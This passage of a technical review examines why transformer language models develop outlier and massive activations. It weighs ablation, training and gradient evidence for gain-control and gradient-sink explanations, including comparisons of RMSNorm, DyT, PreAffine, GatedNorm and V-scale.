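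The contrast is sharpest on SWDE, a task of extracting facts from web pages. In the smaller model, accuracy fell from 30.5% to 2.3% when the denominator was recomputed, but only to 29.7% when it was held fixed. In the larger model, accuracy fell from 53.1% to 41.4% when the denominator was recomputed and to 19.5% when it was held fixed.

The larger model's result may occur because holding the denominator fixed leaves the first token's normalized vector close to zero. Its outliers are gone, and its other coordinates stay as small as they were when the outliers were present. Recomputing the denominator gives attention a vector of normal length, which may partly replace the missing one. The held-denominator condition is therefore also unlike anything in the model's training. Su and colleagues did not test this explanation.

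Their controls have a limitation similar to that of the Llama 2 controls. Deleting four random coordinates had almost no effect, but it left the denominator nearly unchanged. They looked for four other coordinates of comparable combined size and found none in the 4,096 cases they examined for each model. A better control might add length in a direction that the next layer ignores, as entropy neurons do.

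Another of their experiments shows that ordinary deletion can easily mislead. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model with only two ordinary attention layers, average accuracy on ten tasks was 62.5% before deletion, 62.6% after deleting the largest coordinate, 61.1% after deleting two and 25.9% after deleting four. The sudden drop fits the gain formula, since any large coordinate that remains can keep the denominator high. But a remaining outlier can also keep the first token's normalised vector distinctive, so the pattern is not evidence for the gain over the direct contribution.

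The held-denominator test fixed the denominator only in the normalisation layer at each edited point, and later layers computed theirs as usual. Su and colleagues also did not report results for the condition that keeps the outliers but excludes them from the denominator. The effect of changing the gain alone has therefore not been measured.

No comparable pair of tests seems to exist for fixed-channel outliers in the middle of a network. Macocco and colleagues held the denominator fixed when they ablated last-layer channels, but they did not repeat the ablation with a recomputed denominator. Channel 1572 of Qwen3-Next would be a good candidate for both tests. It could be deleted at every token, first with the denominator held fixed and then with it recomputed. If only the second deletion did serious harm, the network would depend on the gain that this channel sets. Replacing the channel's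 value with its average would then show whether the model needs the gain to vary between tokens.

Even a clear result would not show whether the gain suppresses interference. To test that, researchers would have to use features they know to be present or absent, and change the gain while keeping the outlier's direct contribution fixed. The gain would suppress interference if raising it let more absent features past the next layer's thresholds, and if this harmed predictions more than the stronger response to present features helped them.

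## Training experiments: removing the outliers or replacing their effect

Ablating outliers disturbs a network that has already adapted to them, so even severe damage does not show that networks need them. If we prevent outliers from the start of training, the network can find another solution. Under the gain-control hypothesis, a network trained without outliers should perform worse if nothing else can adjust the gain, and a network with another way to adjust the gain should develop smaller outliers.

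Qiu and colleagues tested both predictions. Their standard model was a pre-norm transformer with 2 billion parameters and 2,048 channels. They trained each version on 120 billion tokens, and when a change added parameters, they narrowed the feed-forward blocks to keep the total constant. Many versions use gated attention, which multiplies the attention output by learned, token-dependent gates. These gates reduce attention sinks and massive activations, leaving mainly the fixed-channel outliers.

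| Model | Learning rate | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 0.0043 | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| RMSNorm, clipped at 1,000 | 0.0043 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| RMSNorm, clipped at 100 or 10 | 0.0043 | – | Diverged |
| RMSNorm, gated attention | 0.0043 | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| The same, clipped at 1,000 | 0.0043 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| The same, clipped at 10 | 0.0043 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 0.0043 | 640 | 1.954 |
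| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 0.0043 | 430 | 1.951 |
| DyT instead of RMSNorm | 0.0005 | 73 | 2.216 |
| DyT, gated attention | 0.002 | 32 | 2.041 |
| DyT, gated attention, gate after DyT | 0.002 | 53 | 1.969 |

A loss difference of 0.01 changes perplexity by about 1%. Qiu and colleagues do not estimate how much the loss varies between random seeds, so the smallest differences in the table may be noise.

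### Clipping the residual stream

Clipping caps every value in the residual stream at a fixed threshold throughout training. Without gated attention, training diverged early at thresholds of 10 and 100. At 1,000, the loss spiked frequently and ended 0.006 above the baseline. With gated attention, the model trained successfully at a threshold of 10, and its loss rose by 0.003.

This contrast suggests that training diverged because clipping removed the massive activations, which attention no longer depends on once it has gates. The contrast does not show whether attention depended on their effect on the gain or on the constant vector they supply, because clipping changes both. Clipping could also disrupt training by itself, since an ordinary clipping function passes no gradient through the values it clips.

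Clipping at 10 hurts performance only slightly, but this result is harder to interpret. In a vector of 2,048 entries, one coordinate of size 10 shrinks ordinary coordinates of size 1 by only about 2%. If the clipped model's ordinary coordinates are about size 1, it does almost as well with practically no gain control from any single channel. But clipping limits the outlier's absolute size, whereas the gain depends on its size relative to the other coordinates. If the ordinary coordinates were ten times smaller, an outlier of 10 would still shrink them by 59%. We would need to know their typical size in the clipped model to tell these cases apart.

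Qiu and colleagues also limited the outliers less directly, by replacing the SiLU in the feed-forward blocks with a sigmoid. The sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, which removes the quadratic growth that lets these blocks produce very large values. The largest activation fell from 6,000 to 1,300, and the loss rose by 0.011. With gated attention, however, the sigmoid version had a slightly lower loss than the SiLU version (1.955 against 1.957). Because the disadvantage disappeared without any gate in the normalisation layers, this result is better evidence about attention than about fixed-channel outliers.

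### Replacing RMSNorm with a pointwise function

Dynamic Tanh, or DyT, replaces the normalisation layer with

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β,

where α is a single learned number. The tanh function compresses large values towards 1 or −1. Because it acts on each coordinate separately, like the element-wise function in Stollenwerk's analysis, a large value in one channel cannot change the gain of the others.

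Qiu and colleagues tried DyT at four learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.004, and it converged only at the lowest. Its largest activation was 73, which fits the idea that outliers are useful only when they can affect a denominator. The final loss of 2.216 was 0.252 above the baseline, which makes the perplexity about 29% higher.

This is a large degradation, but DyT removes more than the outliers' influence. RMSNorm brings every token's vector to the same overall size, even when the vector has no outliers, and DyT does not. Losing this ordinary normalisation could explain the poor result.

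The results were more informative when Qiu and colleagues gave DyT other ways to rescale. Gated attention allowed it to train at higher learning rates and lowered its loss to 2.041. Adding another gate after each DyT layer, computed from all the channels together, lowered the loss by a further 0.072, to 1.969, at the same learning rate. Adding the corresponding gate to the RMSNorm model lowered its loss by only 0.006. Rescaling that depends on the whole vector evidently helps, and RMSNorm already provides much of it. The comparison does not show how much of RMSNorm's contribution depends on outliers.

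### PreAffine: moving the outlier into a parameter

PreAffine keeps RMSNorm but multiplies its input by a learned vector λ, with one entry for each channel:

PreAffineRMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (λ ⊙ x)/RMS(λ ⊙ x).

A scale λ applied before the division changes the denominator, which γ cannot do because it is applied afterwards. With both, training can separately adjust how much a channel contributes to the denominator and how much of it reaches the next block. Since γ already scales each channel's output, λ adds only the control over the denominator.

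Adding PreAffine to the model with gated attention reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and the loss by 0.003. In a larger, 24.6-billion-parameter model, it reduced the largest activation from 1,960 to 988. The outlier in channel 304, described earlier, disappeared from the residual stream. Outliers still surged during the first tenth of training and then declined. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the network needs them until some entries of λ are large enough to replace their effect.

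The learned values fit this account. Channel 1326 has a λ of 7.19 but a γ of only 0.06, so its direct output is multiplied by 7.19 × 0.06 = 0.43.

This is better evidence for gain control than a small γ on an ordinary outlier channel, because a small γ might only protect the next block. The network could have kept the channel small by leaving λ near 1 or reducing λ, but training raised the channel's weight in the denominator and then suppressed its direct effect. We can't entirely rule out that the optimiser enlarges entries of λ as a side effect, for the same reason that it enlarges activations.

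### GatedNorm: supplying the gain explicitly

GatedNorm adds a gate after RMSNorm. With y = RMSNorm(x), it computes

g = sigmoid(W₂ · SiLU(W₁ y)), output = g ⊙ y.

The matrix W₁ reduces the vector to 16 numbers, and W₂ expands them into one gate for each channel. Each gate lies between 0 and 1 and can depend on the whole vector. The gates add 3.7 million parameters to the 2-billion-parameter model, about 0.2% of the total, and slow it by about 5%.

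GatedNorm lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. In a model with linear attention, which has no massive activations but still develops fixed-channel outliers, it lowered the largest activation from 510 to 110 and the loss from 1.933 to 1.929. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, outliers stayed small from the beginning of training, without the early surge seen with PreAffine.

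The learned scales also changed. The γ furthest from 1 was 0.73 with GatedNorm, compared with 0.004 in the baseline and 0.06 with PreAffine. When outliers are small, there is little need to suppress any channel strongly, so this result is consistent with both gain control and the simpler explanation that γ protects against outliers.

Qiu and colleagues then tested the methods in two larger models that mix linear and ordinary attention. The table gives average scores on eleven benchmarks covering knowledge, science, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. All versions use gated attention. In the 4-bit row, each weight and activation has only 16 possible values. Before reducing the precision, the researchers applied SmoothQuant, which moves some of the variation in scale from activations into weights.

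| Model | Gated attention only | With PreAffine | With GatedNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | 41.73 | 42.85 | 43.11 |
| 24.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 52.71 | 52.99 | 54.79 |
| The same 24.6-billion model at 4 bits | 51.23 | 50.23 | 53.56 |

GatedNorm improved both models, but over a third of the larger model's gain came from one mathematics benchmark, which rose from 53.92 to 62.70. GatedNorm also lost the least at 4-bit precision, 1.2 points compared with 1.5 for gated attention alone and 2.8 for PreAffine. Outliers are a problem at low precision because nearby numbers share a scale, so if one is very large, the small ones may all round to zero. PreAffine still produces large values inside the normalisation, whereas GatedNorm tends to give smaller gates to channels with large values.

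### One shared gate compared with one gate per channel

Qiu and colleagues also tried a simpler GatedNorm with one gate per token, shared by all channels. It reduced fixed-channel outliers about as much as the version with a gate per channel, but the model performed about the same as the one without GatedNorm.

The shared gate provides a common factor that can change from token to token, which is almost exactly the role of an outlier under the gain-control hypothesis. With the gate, the network no longer developed such large outliers, as the hypothesis predicts. Performance hardly improved, which would make sense if the outliers had already provided this factor well enough.

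Separate gates can weaken some channels and leave others unchanged, which an outlier cannot do through the denominator. Their additional benefit must therefore come from something other than gain control, so GatedNorm's better benchmark scores do not measure how much gain control helps. Selective scaling could in principle also reduce interference, but Qiu and colleagues did not measure this.

A gate might also reduce outliers for reasons unrelated to a token-dependent gain, for example by changing how the network learns. To test this for gates on attention, Sun and colleagues compared gates that respond to the current activations with gates that learn a fixed value, in 7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The responsive gates reduced the largest value from 3,818 to between 186 and 316, while the fixed gates reduced it only to between 1,797 and 1,922. Perplexity was between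 10.0 and 10.2 in every case. The ability to respond to the input thus accounts for much of the reduction. However, these gates mainly affect massive activations, so we would learn more about fixed-channel outliers by running the same control for GatedNorm.

Replacing the gate's sigmoid with tanh, SiLU or no function made outliers unstable during training when each channel had its own gate, and made training diverge when the gate was shared. An unrestricted common factor therefore cannot replace the outlier, which always reduces the other coordinates.

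### Models that do well without outliers

Qiu and colleagues conclude that rescaling by outliers is essential for stable training and good performance. Other training experiments contradict this, at least in its general form. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, had already removed the standard normalisation layers without losing performance. Their Outlier Protected block makes three changes to compensate:

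1. It multiplies each block's output by a factor below 1 before adding it to the residual stream, so that the stream does not grow too quickly with depth.
2. It applies QK-Norm inside each attention head, which prevents attention from collapsing onto a single token.
3. It can also rescale the input to the feed-forward nonlinearity by a constant.

He et al. compared this block with a standard pre-norm block on a collection of books. At 100 million parameters, perplexity was 18.9 with this block and 19.1 with pre-norm. The two tied at 320 million parameters (16.2) and at 1.2 billion (13.9). These models were trained on at most 4.5 billion tokens, very few by current standards. In longer runs, the 1.2-billion-parameter model still closely matched pre-norm after 90 billion tokens, and a 7-billion-parameter model matched it after 6 billion.

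To measure outliers, He and colleagues used a form of kurtosis. They computed the root mean square sⱼ of each channel over many tokens, and then

K = mean(sⱼ⁴)/mean(sⱼ²)².

K is 1 if all channels are equally large and d, the number of channels, if only one is nonzero. In the 7-billion-parameter models, K averaged more than 600 across layers when pre-norm was used, but peaked below 10 without the normalisation layers.

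We can convert K into a gain because K is roughly dp² when a single channel accounts for a share p of the squared length. For an assumed width of 4,096, a K of 600 corresponds to a share of 38%, which would shrink the ordinary coordinates by about a fifth. A K of 10 corresponds to a share of about 5%, which would shrink them by 2%. However, K mixes both kinds of outlier. A value of 1,000 at one token in 512 gives its channel a root mean square of 44 but doesn't change the denominators of the other 511 tokens.

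The Outlier Protected block has no residual-stream denominator for an outlier to control, so its performance shows that a transformer can do without this kind of gain control. However, each head still normalises its queries and keys. When He and colleagues removed the normalisation layers without any such control over attention, training became unstable. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, models with DyT tolerated high learning rates only when they also used gated attention. Both results suggest that a large part of normalisation's contribution to stability comes from its effect on attention.

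Sun and colleagues replaced RMSNorm with DyT, the same change that had hurt performance so much in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. In their 7-billion-parameter model, DyT reached a perplexity of 10.0, against 10.1 for the pre-norm baseline. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, but the share of heads with an attention sink rose from 46% to 61%. From this and related experiments, Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations are a by-product of pre-norm design, and that language models make use of these activations but can work without them.

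### Whether the learning rate explains the conflict

The two DyT results are too far apart to be random variation. If DyT had raised the loss by 0.252 in Sun and colleagues' experiment, their DyT model would have had a perplexity of about 13 instead of 10.0. The most obvious difference between the two experiments is the learning rate. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 for their baseline and changed only the normalisation for the DyT run. Qiu and colleagues used 0.0043, about 14 times as high, for their RMSNorm model. He and colleagues, who also got good results without standard normalisation, used 0.001 at 1.2 billion parameters and 0.0003 at 7 billion.

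Qiu and colleagues thus compared an RMSNorm model trained at a learning rate of 0.0043 with a DyT model trained at 0.0005. The lower learning rate could explain some of the gap, but they do not report an RMSNorm run at 0.0005, so we cannot tell how much.

The learning-rate tests of Sun and colleagues give an idea of how much the learning rate alone could affect the loss. Their pre-norm baseline had a perplexity of 10.0 at a learning rate of 0.0006 and 11.8 at 0.000075. Lowering the rate eightfold therefore raised the loss by about 0.17, roughly two thirds of the 0.252 gap, without any change to the normalisation. This comparison is only a rough guide because the two sets of models differ in size, data and other settings, but the 0.252 gap is still not a reliable measure of the effect of losing the outliers.

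These results could plausibly be reconciled if DyT works well at moderate learning rates, while RMSNorm also permits much higher ones. Rescaling would then mainly make training faster or more stable, and a trained network could perform the same task without it. This fits the GPT-2 models that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned to work with constant denominators, since those models had already learned with LayerNorm.

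The learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation. The extra gate improved DyT by 0.072 at a fixed learning rate of 0.002, so rescaling helped somewhat even there. The setup of DyT may also matter, since Zhu and LeCun, who worked with Sun, had helped to develop DyT and might have configured it more favourably. A straightforward test would compare RMSNorm and DyT in the same model, each over the full range of learning rates, but this comparison is missing.

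Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not investigate why rescaling is necessary for effective training. In the abstract for a later talk, *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu describes rescaling as crucial for stabilising optimisation. This claim is more specific than saying that training needs outliers, and it fits the learning-rate results better, but it does not identify the mechanism.

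### Outliers without per-channel scales

Removing the per-channel scales might prevent outliers if they develop because they let the network combine a large denominator with a small γ. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested this in a 200-million-parameter model by replacing LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has a single learned scale for all channels. The model performed as well as before, and its outliers were at least as pronounced.

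He et al. trained models with 130 million parameters and found outliers with LayerNorm, with RMSNorm, and with RMSNorm without a learned scale. The version without a scale had the highest kurtosis. They also found outliers in post-norm models.

These results rule out the learned scale as a necessary cause, but they do not rule out gain control, because the weight matrices after the normalisation layer can still suppress the outlier's direct contribution, as we saw earlier. The results also don't explain why the large component occupies a single channel. RMSNorm with one shared scale treats all directions alike, so the architecture gives no reason to favour individual channels.

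### The optimiser as a cause

Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient. Because it scales each parameter separately, rotating the coordinate system changes the direction of the update, which does not happen with plain gradient descent.

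One model had a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and all the blocks. It reached essentially the same loss as without the rotation, and its residual stream no longer had outlier coordinates. But the outliers reappeared when the residual stream's values were rotated back into the coordinates used inside the blocks. In a second model, each read and write had its own rotation, and the heavy tails almost disappeared with no loss of performance. Outliers aligned with channels therefore depend on blocks sharing a coordinate system, and a model can train well without them.

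He and colleagues provided more direct evidence by comparing Adam with SOAP, an optimiser that applies the same kind of update after rotating the parameters into coordinates based on recent gradients. In a pre-norm model with 125 million parameters, switching from Adam to SOAP reduced the average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. Lowering the learning rate also produced smaller outliers, as did increasing the constant that Adam adds to its divisor. A larger constant makes the updates depend less on each parameter's gradient history, but in the 7-billion-parameter pre-norm model it also slowed learning considerably.

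Even if Adam causes outliers, the network may still use them, and later weights can come to depend on them. The evidence about the optimiser mainly explains why a large component lines up with a channel. It does not establish whether the network would benefit from an equally large component in some other direction.

### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined several of these ideas in a Llama-style model with 1.4 billion parameters. They kept the normalisation layers, so their model could still use an outlier to control the gain. They made three changes to prevent outliers:

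- They replaced Adam with Muon for most parameters. Muon adjusts each weight matrix's update so that its strength is about equal in all the directions it covers, rather than scaling each parameter separately.
- They gave each normalisation layer a single learned scale.
- They added a learned matrix after the input embedding and another before the output matrix, to spread any large values over many channels. They still trained the embeddings themselves with Adam, because using Muon there was slower.

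The table compares combinations of these changes after training on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis is 0 for normally distributed values and large when there are extreme outliers. It differs from the K used by He and colleagues, so values of the two measures are not comparable. The last column gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks at 4-bit precision.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Accuracy at 4 bits |
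|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 | 26.8% |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 | 29.0% |
| Muon for all parameters | 361 | 11.7 | 26.3% |
| Muon and embedding matrices | 703 | 12.3 | 30.4% |
| Muon and single scale | 67 | 11.2 | 36.4% |
| All three changes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 37.5% |

The complete method almost eliminated outlier coordinates and achieved slightly better perplexity than Adam. Park and colleagues then trained the model on 1 trillion tokens, and outliers still did not develop. This is strong evidence that a model can perform well without large individual coordinates, even at the training lengths common for models of this size. Attention sinks remained, as they did in the DyT model of Sun and colleagues.

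The table also shows that neither the optimiser nor the learned scales are the sole cause, and the two seem to reinforce each other. Switching to Muon while leaving the embeddings to Adam reduced kurtosis only from 1,819 to 1,575. Replacing the per-channel scales with a single scale then reduced it to 67, although removing per-channel scales had not helped Elhage and colleagues or He and colleagues, who used Adam.

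A model with low kurtosis may still have gain control. As the algebra showed, a large component spread over many channels can shrink the rest of the vector without producing any outlier coordinate, so it could leave the kurtosis near 0. The rotation experiment of Elhage and colleagues shows that outliers can go undetected in this way. One could check for such a component by averaging the residual vectors over many tokens and measuring how much of each token's squared length lies along that average.

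### A protected channel for the output

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested another possible reason for outliers. The residual stream serves both as working memory, which blocks constantly change, and as the store for the final answer. Outliers might be a makeshift way to keep something stable despite these conflicting roles. If so, separating the roles should make outliers unnecessary.

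Vemula gave the network two streams. Blocks can write to the working stream D and erase from it. The output stream C only accumulates, and by the end of training the model makes its prediction from C alone. After each block, C changes according to

C ← C + c·P(D),

where c is a learned gate and P is a learned map that starts as the identity. With suitable settings, the design reduces to an ordinary pre-norm transformer.

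Vemula trained versions with 160 million and 290 million parameters and compared them with standard models of similar perplexity. At the larger size, the largest channel in the standard model was 28.3 times the median channel. The largest channel in the output stream C was only 7.0 times the median, but at the first token it was 3.36 times its average size, compared with 1.01 times in the standard model. A stronger penalty on writing to C raised the first-token ratio to 4.69. Vemula interprets the return of the outlier as evidence that it has a function, but does not identify the function.

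A simpler possibility is that the outlier was copied from D into C without being useful there. C is a sum of transformed copies of D, and the transformation begins as the identity, so an outlier in D will pass into C unless training removes it. The largest channel was in fact the same in both streams. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the 290-million-parameter models had a perplexity of about 56, worse than the 41 of the smaller ones, which suggests that the larger models were not fully trained.

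The outlier in C is also too small to do much as a gain control. If there are about 1,000 channels and the ordinary coordinates are roughly normally distributed, a channel at 7 times the median shrinks the others by only about 1% at a typical token. At the first token, the reduction would be about 10%. If the outlier has a function in C, that function is probably not to change the gain of most tokens.

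## Gradient measurements: how a large denominator shrinks the gradient

A large denominator shrinks ordinary coordinates in the forward pass, when the network computes its predictions. It also shrinks the gradients that training computes in the backward pass. The gradient at a vector describes how the loss would change if the vector changed slightly. According to a rival account, massive activations are useful mainly because they shrink gradients.

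### Why the gradient carries a factor of 1/rms(x)

Xiong and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that normalisation and its position strongly affect gradient sizes at the start of training. For RMSNorm, we can derive the effect by changing the input x slightly and seeing how the output responds:

1. A small change δ perpendicular to x leaves the vector's length, and so the denominator, almost unchanged. The output changes by γ ⊙ δ/rms(x).
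2. A small change along x scales the vector and the denominator together, so the output does not change.
3. Backpropagation applies the same operations to the gradient in reverse order. If g_y is the gradient at the output, the gradient at the input is g_x = P(γ ⊙ g_y)/rms(x), where P removes the component along x.

Multiplying by γ lengthens a vector by a factor of at most max|γ|, and P cannot lengthen it at all. This gives the bound

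|g_x| ≤ max|γ| · |g_y|/rms(x).

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, prove the gradient bound for RMSNorm with the small constant ε included. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) gives the equivalent bound for LayerNorm, with σ in place of rms(x).

In the earlier example of an outlier of 1,000 among 4,096 channels, the denominator is 15.7. With γ = 1, at most 6.4% of the gradient's length gets through, the same factor as the forward gain. P removes the component along x, and x points almost entirely along the outlier's channel, so only about 0.4% of that channel's gradient remains even before the division by 15.7. The outlier therefore receives almost no direct signal from the next block to grow or shrink.

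Doubling every entry of x leaves RMSNorm's output unchanged but halves the gradient at its input, because the gradient is inversely proportional to the size of the whole vector.

In a pre-norm model, the denominator directly shrinks only the gradient that returns through the block. The residual path carries another part of the gradient past the block unchanged.

A large activation can also increase some gradients. The gradient on the last weight matrix of a feed-forward block is the product of the block's hidden activations and the gradient at its output. Writing a very large value usually requires large hidden activations, so *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that massive activations can make pre-norm training unstable. Later denominators may shrink the gradient at the output while the hidden activations enlarge the product.

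### How attention sinks collect gradients

Chen and colleagues connect this factor to attention sinks. In an attention head, each token t receives a weighted sum of the value vectors of earlier tokens and its own. If a_ts is the weight that token t gives to token s, and g_t is the gradient at the head's output for token t, the gradient at the value vector of token s is

Σₜ a_ts g_t.

The attention weights that carry information forward from the sink also carry gradients back to it. Suppose 1,000 tokens each put half of their attention on the first token. If their gradients have equal length, the first token receives 500 times the gradient of one token when they all point in the same direction, and about 16 times when their directions are unrelated. By comparison, the average token receives a total attention weight of about 1, because the weights each token assigns sum to 1.

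Chen and colleagues call a token with such a concentrated gradient a gradient sink. They measured the gradient at the normalised input to attention, and divided its length at the first token by the average over the next 31 tokens. The median ratio across layers was typically between 10 and 100, both in models they trained and in released models such as Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the released models, they computed gradients on a new batch of text, so these may differ from the gradients during the original training.

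The excess came mainly through the value vectors and, to a lesser extent, the keys. The first token's query gradient is exactly zero because that token can attend only to itself, so its query has no effect.

Chen and colleagues then followed the gradient back through each attention block. It grew most at the first token, but RMSNorm also shrank it most there, so its length in the residual stream usually changed little across the block. This is what we would expect if massive activations kept the gradient under control. But the formula implies that RMSNorm shrinks the gradient strongly at large vectors, whatever made them large, so the measurement cannot show that training produced them for this purpose.

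### The V-scale experiment

If massive activations are a response to gradient sinks, reducing the gradient in another way should make them smaller. To test this, Chen and colleagues replaced each value vector v with

v · |v|²/(|v|² + C),

where C is a learned number for each head that starts near the typical squared length of v. This change, called V-scale, hardly affects long value vectors but strongly shrinks short ones. When |v|² is far below C, the gradient at v is at most about 3|v|²/C times what it would otherwise be. The first token usually has a very short value vector, so V-scale weakens its gradient much more than those of other tokens.

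They trained models with 0.1, 0.3 and 1 billion parameters on 10 to 26 billion tokens, with and without V-scale. With V-scale, the attention sinks remained and became slightly stronger in several layers. The massive activations shrank considerably, as did the large feed-forward outputs that create them. The first row of the table is for the 0.3-billion-parameter models, and the rest are for the 1-billion-parameter models.

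| Measurement | Standard | V-scale |
|---|---|---|
| Median gradient-sink ratio | 40.3 | 5.6 |
| WikiText perplexity | 22.84 | 22.83 |
| Average accuracy on ten tasks | 51.6% | 52.2% |
| Retrieval with several keys | 65.0% | 71.6% |
| WikiText perplexity, 8-bit with fixed range | 33.55 | 25.46 |
| Retrieval with several keys, 8-bit with fixed range | 2.8% | 56.0% |

In the last two rows, all tokens share one fixed range for rounding activations to 8 bits, so the results are sensitive to massive activations. The V-scale model does much better in these rows, which is further evidence that its extreme values are smaller.

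V-scale alone cannot separate the two accounts, because it also changes the forward pass. It makes it easier for a head to keep the first token's contribution small by giving it a near-zero value vector, so the head may no longer need a massive activation to produce that vector. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a control that adjusted only the gradients. Attention sinks again remained while massive activations shrank, so changing the backward pass is enough to reduce massive activations.

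This is the best evidence for the gradient account, but another explanation is possible. Even if massive activations serve only the forward pass, the network still learns them through gradients, so weakening the gradient at the first token may weaken the training signal that produces them.

It is also unclear why training would favour smaller gradients. Gradient descent reduces the loss, not the size of the gradient, and Adam largely cancels any constant factor in a parameter's gradient. A benefit would more plausibly come from balancing the gradients from different tokens, since a very large gradient from the first token could outweigh the others in the weights that all tokens share.

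Gated attention gives a similar result. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) compared models using the Pythia-410m architecture, with and without gates on the attention output. Gates reduced average attention to the first token from 0.084 to 0.013, the relative size of that token's value gradient from 25.4 to 5.7, and the measure of massive activations from 320 to 67. Because all three fell together, this comparison is weaker evidence about cause than the V-scale result, where the attention sinks remained.

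### One channel or the whole vector

The gradient bound contains rms(x), which depends on every channel. McClendon and colleagues tested whether the largest channel nevertheless has a special role in their 51-million-parameter model. They took the seven channels that are largest at the sink token and removed them one at a time, by zeroing all the weights that write to the channel. For each removal, they ran one forward and one backward pass without further training.

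If the gradient is proportional to 1/rms(x), its length multiplied by rms(x) should stay constant. Removing the largest channel gave a product of 0.94, within the range of 0.89 to 0.95 for the other channels.

However, removing this channel changed rms(x) by only about 5%. Even if the gradient had not changed, the product would have changed by only about 5%, which is less than the spread between 0.89 and 0.95. The results are consistent with the 1/rms(x) law but too weak to confirm it.

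A second experiment gives better evidence that the total size matters. McClendon and colleagues enlarged the sink token's vector either by doubling the weights that write to its largest channel or by scaling up its 16 largest channels together. Both changes increased rms(x) by the same amount, but the first altered the vector's direction 11 times as much. After 300 more training steps, 73% of the excess size had disappeared in the first case and 71% in the second. Training evidently reduced the token's overall size regardless of which channels had been enlarged.

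A 5% fall in rms(x) means that the largest channel held only about 10% of the squared length. Many other channels therefore contributed to the denominator, and so to the forward gain, which weakens the idea that one coordinate controls the denominator.

Fully trained models may behave differently. In the small model, the sizes of the leading channels form a continuous range, while in trained Pythia models a few channels are much larger than the rest. To measure this gap, McClendon and colleagues sorted the channels by size and found the largest ratio between neighbours. In Pythia-410m, this ratio rose from about 1 early in training to about 17 at the end. By then, removing the three largest channels from the sink token's vector would reduce rms(x) by about 90%.

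The difference is at least partly due to training length. The 51-million-parameter model saw only about 2 billion tokens, and Pythia-410m also began without a clear gap between its channels. The matched experiments need other channels of similar size for comparison, so we cannot assume their results hold late in training.

Ablating one channel can fail to reveal a function it shares with others, even when only a few channels dominate. When McClendon and colleagues removed one of the three main channels from an intermediate version of Pythia-410m, average attention to the sink fell by only 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

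### What weight decay controls

The gradient bound explains why a larger vector might be useful, but not why its growth stops. McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, strongly influences that growth. They continued training the small model from a point near the peak of its activations. Without weight decay, the median activation kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate declined.

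They then varied the strength of weight decay, λ, between 0.05 and 0.4. The largest activation peaked earlier when decay was stronger, and its peak size was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling λ roughly halved the peak. Without weight decay, the activation did not peak during the experiment.

McClendon and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between weight decay and the growth produced by their optimizer, AdamW. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients supporting the large channels were far too small to offset weight decay. But AdamW, like Adam, rescales gradients, so a small, persistent gradient can still produce a substantial update. After rescaling, the gradient updates supporting the large channels exceeded the decay.

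In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect of one more AdamW step on a Llama-style model and found a similar balance. The step would have enlarged the massive activations in every layer. Most of this increase came from the optimiser's stored averages of earlier gradients, while weight decay acted against it.

The balance does not explain the later decline. At a decay strength of 0.1, the weights that write to the largest channel kept growing after its activation had peaked, but produced less activation relative to their size. McClendon and colleagues do not identify the cause.

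### Whether the forward and backward accounts exclude each other

The two accounts are compatible, since the same denominator shrinks both the ordinary coordinates and the gradient. Chen and colleagues present gradient regulation as a complement to forward explanations. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* offers one such explanation, in which massive activations give later layers a nearly constant representation to use. The activations might first grow because of the gradient, and later layers might then come to depend on that representation.

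The effect on gradients cannot explain why deleting massive activations ruins a trained model, because a model computes no gradients when it makes predictions. That damage must come from the forward pass. But the V-scale models performed about as well with much smaller massive activations, so whatever these activations do in the forward pass, they largely don't need to be so extreme.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues offer a third explanation for why massive activations persist. They found that blocks put unusually small weights on the massive channels when reading the residual stream, but continue to write to them, so later blocks have little information to correct the large values. This "read-blindness" would also be consistent with the massive channels acting purely as gain control.

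But the value matrix is only partly insensitive to massive channels. In the 1.28-billion-parameter model, even in the layer where the matrix is least sensitive to a typical massive channel, its squared weight on that channel is about a third of the average. The weight itself is therefore almost 60% of normal, so an outlier that remains dozens of times larger than the other inputs would still contribute a great deal.

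Gradient sinks also do not clearly explain fixed-channel outliers, which appear even at tokens that receive little attention. Such an outlier shrinks the gradient at all these tokens, but shrinking it by a common factor would not correct an imbalance between the first token and the rest. If massive activations grow because of gradient sinks, their size depends on how much gradient a token receives, not on how many interfering features it stores in overlapping directions.

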